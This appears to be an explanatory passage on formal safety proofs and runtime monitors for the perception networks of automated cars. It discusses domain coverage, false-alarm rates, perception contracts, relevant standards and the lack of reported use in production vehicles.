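An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which an automated driving system is designed. A proof rarely covers all of it. The simplest check is to list these conditions and write next to each one the variable that represents it in the proof and the range that variable covers. The proof does not cover a condition that has no variable, such as rain in a proof that varies only the height of the sun.

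Zhao and colleagues propose a way to express coverage as a number. If the domain consists of N_ODD scenarios of agreed size and N_sv of them are verified as safe, the coverage is

r = N_sv / N_ODD

With five kinds of weather and four kinds of light, a proof for dry daylight covers one combination in 20, or 5%. That figure means little unless each combination is weighted by how common and how dangerous it is, because most driving may take place in dry daylight and most of the danger may lie in other conditions. The figure also depends on an agreement about how much a single scenario covers. Zhao and colleagues assume such an agreement for the sake of argument.

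A more direct test is to take one recorded image from each of 1,000 independent drives across the domain and count how many lie in Z. If none do, then with 95% confidence Z contains at most about 0.3% of such images. For a pixel box around one photograph, the count will almost certainly be zero. This doesn't make the proof false, but it means the proof covers almost none of the images a car records in ordinary driving.

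### Monitoring inner-layer values

Some assumptions can be checked only while the car is driving. For example, the right-hand-bend proof by Cheng and colleagues assumes that the values in a late layer stay within the ranges seen in training, and their monitor checks that they do.

 

The check takes little compute because a single instruction calculates the differences between neighbouring neurons. Cheng and colleagues recommend such a monitor even without a proof, because unusual values may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left its operational design domain.

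The ranges determine how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Suppose they come from 10,000 independent images. For a new image of the same kind, the probability that a given neuron's value falls above or below its range is at most 2 in 10,001. For 100 neurons, the probability of an alarm can reach 2% per image, or an average of one alarm every five seconds at ten images per second. Guaranteeing at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours this way would take about seven billion images. Engineers can widen the ranges instead, but then the proof has to cover more combinations of values and may fail.

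### Monitors that see only estimates

A perception contract can't be tested directly while the car is driving, because it relates the estimate to the true state and the car has only the estimate. Suppose the contract is |y − d| ≤ 7, where y is the estimated distance to an obstacle in meters and d is the true distance, and the network reports 30 m. This satisfies the contract if the obstacle is 35 m away and violates it if the obstacle is 20 m away, and the monitor can't tell which.

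The monitor can compute the contract's *preimage*, the set of all true states in which the contract permits this estimate. For a reading of 30 m, the preimage is every distance from 23 to 37 m. Mitra and colleagues describe work that uses the preimage to correct the vehicle's behaviour during operation. In the toy example, the car can brake whenever the preimage includes a distance of 28 m or less, which means braking at readings of 35 m or less.

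Preimages can also reveal some violations. If the car moves at 20 m/s, the range of 23 to 37 m becomes 21 to 35 m at the next reading. If that reading is 45 m, it allows only distances from 38 to 52 m. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the readings violated the contract. But if the network always overestimates the distance by 10 m, the readings are consistent with each other and the monitor never detects the violation.

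Another approach monitors the sequence of estimates with an *automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as each estimate arrives. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that generates such automata for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The method first assumes that the network may output anything, then works out which sequences of outputs keep the aircraft safe. Because the monitor cannot observe the aircraft's true position, the method states this condition using only the estimates.

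For the toy car, part of the automaton is a counter. The car starts between 59 and 61 m away and moves 2 m between readings. At the 17th reading it is between 27 and 29 m away, and it needs 26 m to stop. If no reading by then has been 35 m or less, the monitor must apply the brakes at once and keep them on. This rule uses no information about the true distance except the starting range, and it catches even a constant overestimate. It never interferes with a network whose error is at most 6 m.

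The monitor becomes much less useful when the starting range is wider. If the car may start anywhere between 50 and 70 m away, the monitor has to brake at the 12th reading because the obstacle could be as close as 28 m. But the obstacle could also be 48 m away, and then the network was right not to brake. Mitra and colleagues report that the method's developers use a probabilistic analysis to measure how permissive their automata are, which helps predict such unnecessary interventions.

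### What a false alarm costs

An alarm is useful only if the car has a safe response to it. Hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and if a driver needs four seconds to take over at 30 m/s, the car travels 120 m in that time. The response therefore needs its own safety analysis, which must account for the vehicles behind.

A low false-alarm rate per image can still mean frequent false alarms. At ten images per second, a rate of one in 10,000 images means a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and one in a million means one about every 28 hours. Requiring several suspicious images in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response to real ones. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 8 m if it waits for five images instead of one, which is more than the largest perception error the toy car can tolerate.

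A proof that depends on a monitor should come with the monitor's alarm rate, measured on drives across the whole operational design domain. If the rate is high, the proof covers only part of the driving. If the monitor raised no alarms, it is worth testing on deliberately unusual images to confirm that it works.

### Standards and regulations

Judging by their published scopes, none of the main standards and rules requires formal verification of a car's perception network:

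- ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. It comes closest to a recommendation, but it is a guide for those who choose to use these methods, in any industry.
- ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as a camera system that misjudges an unusual scene. Zhao and colleagues summarise its goal as minimising unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. It permits formal verification as one source of evidence.
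- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the approach of ISO 21448 and of the older functional safety standard ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It centres on an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. A proof can be part of that evidence.
- The UN rules on automated driving rely mainly on audits of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring of vehicles in service. They leave room for a proof but don't depend on one.

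The UN rules were still changing in 2026, and a standard's scope doesn't list every detailed recommendation, so anyone preparing a vehicle for approval should check the current texts. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Germany's 2021 law on automated vehicles requires an accident prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. Zhao and colleagues argue that deciding whether damage was unavoidable requires a formal analysis, but this is their interpretation, and the passage they quote mentions neither formal verification nor perception.

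### Use in released vehicles

There appears to be no public report of a carmaker or supplier using such a proof for the perception network of a released vehicle. The closest case is the Audi network that Cheng and colleagues studied. Audi helped fund the research, and the network was meant as a standby for a conventional perception system. But Cheng and colleagues present a preliminary evaluation with data from one stretch of motorway, and don't claim that the network or its monitor went into a production car.

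Companies may use these methods internally without publishing the results. In their 2022 comparison, Zhao and colleagues describe formal methods as less common in industry than simulated tests. Aviation companies have been more visible. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark to the competition and said it aimed to provide a realistic example for future aircraft systems, but the benchmark's networks estimate the remaining life of mechanical parts and don't read camera images.
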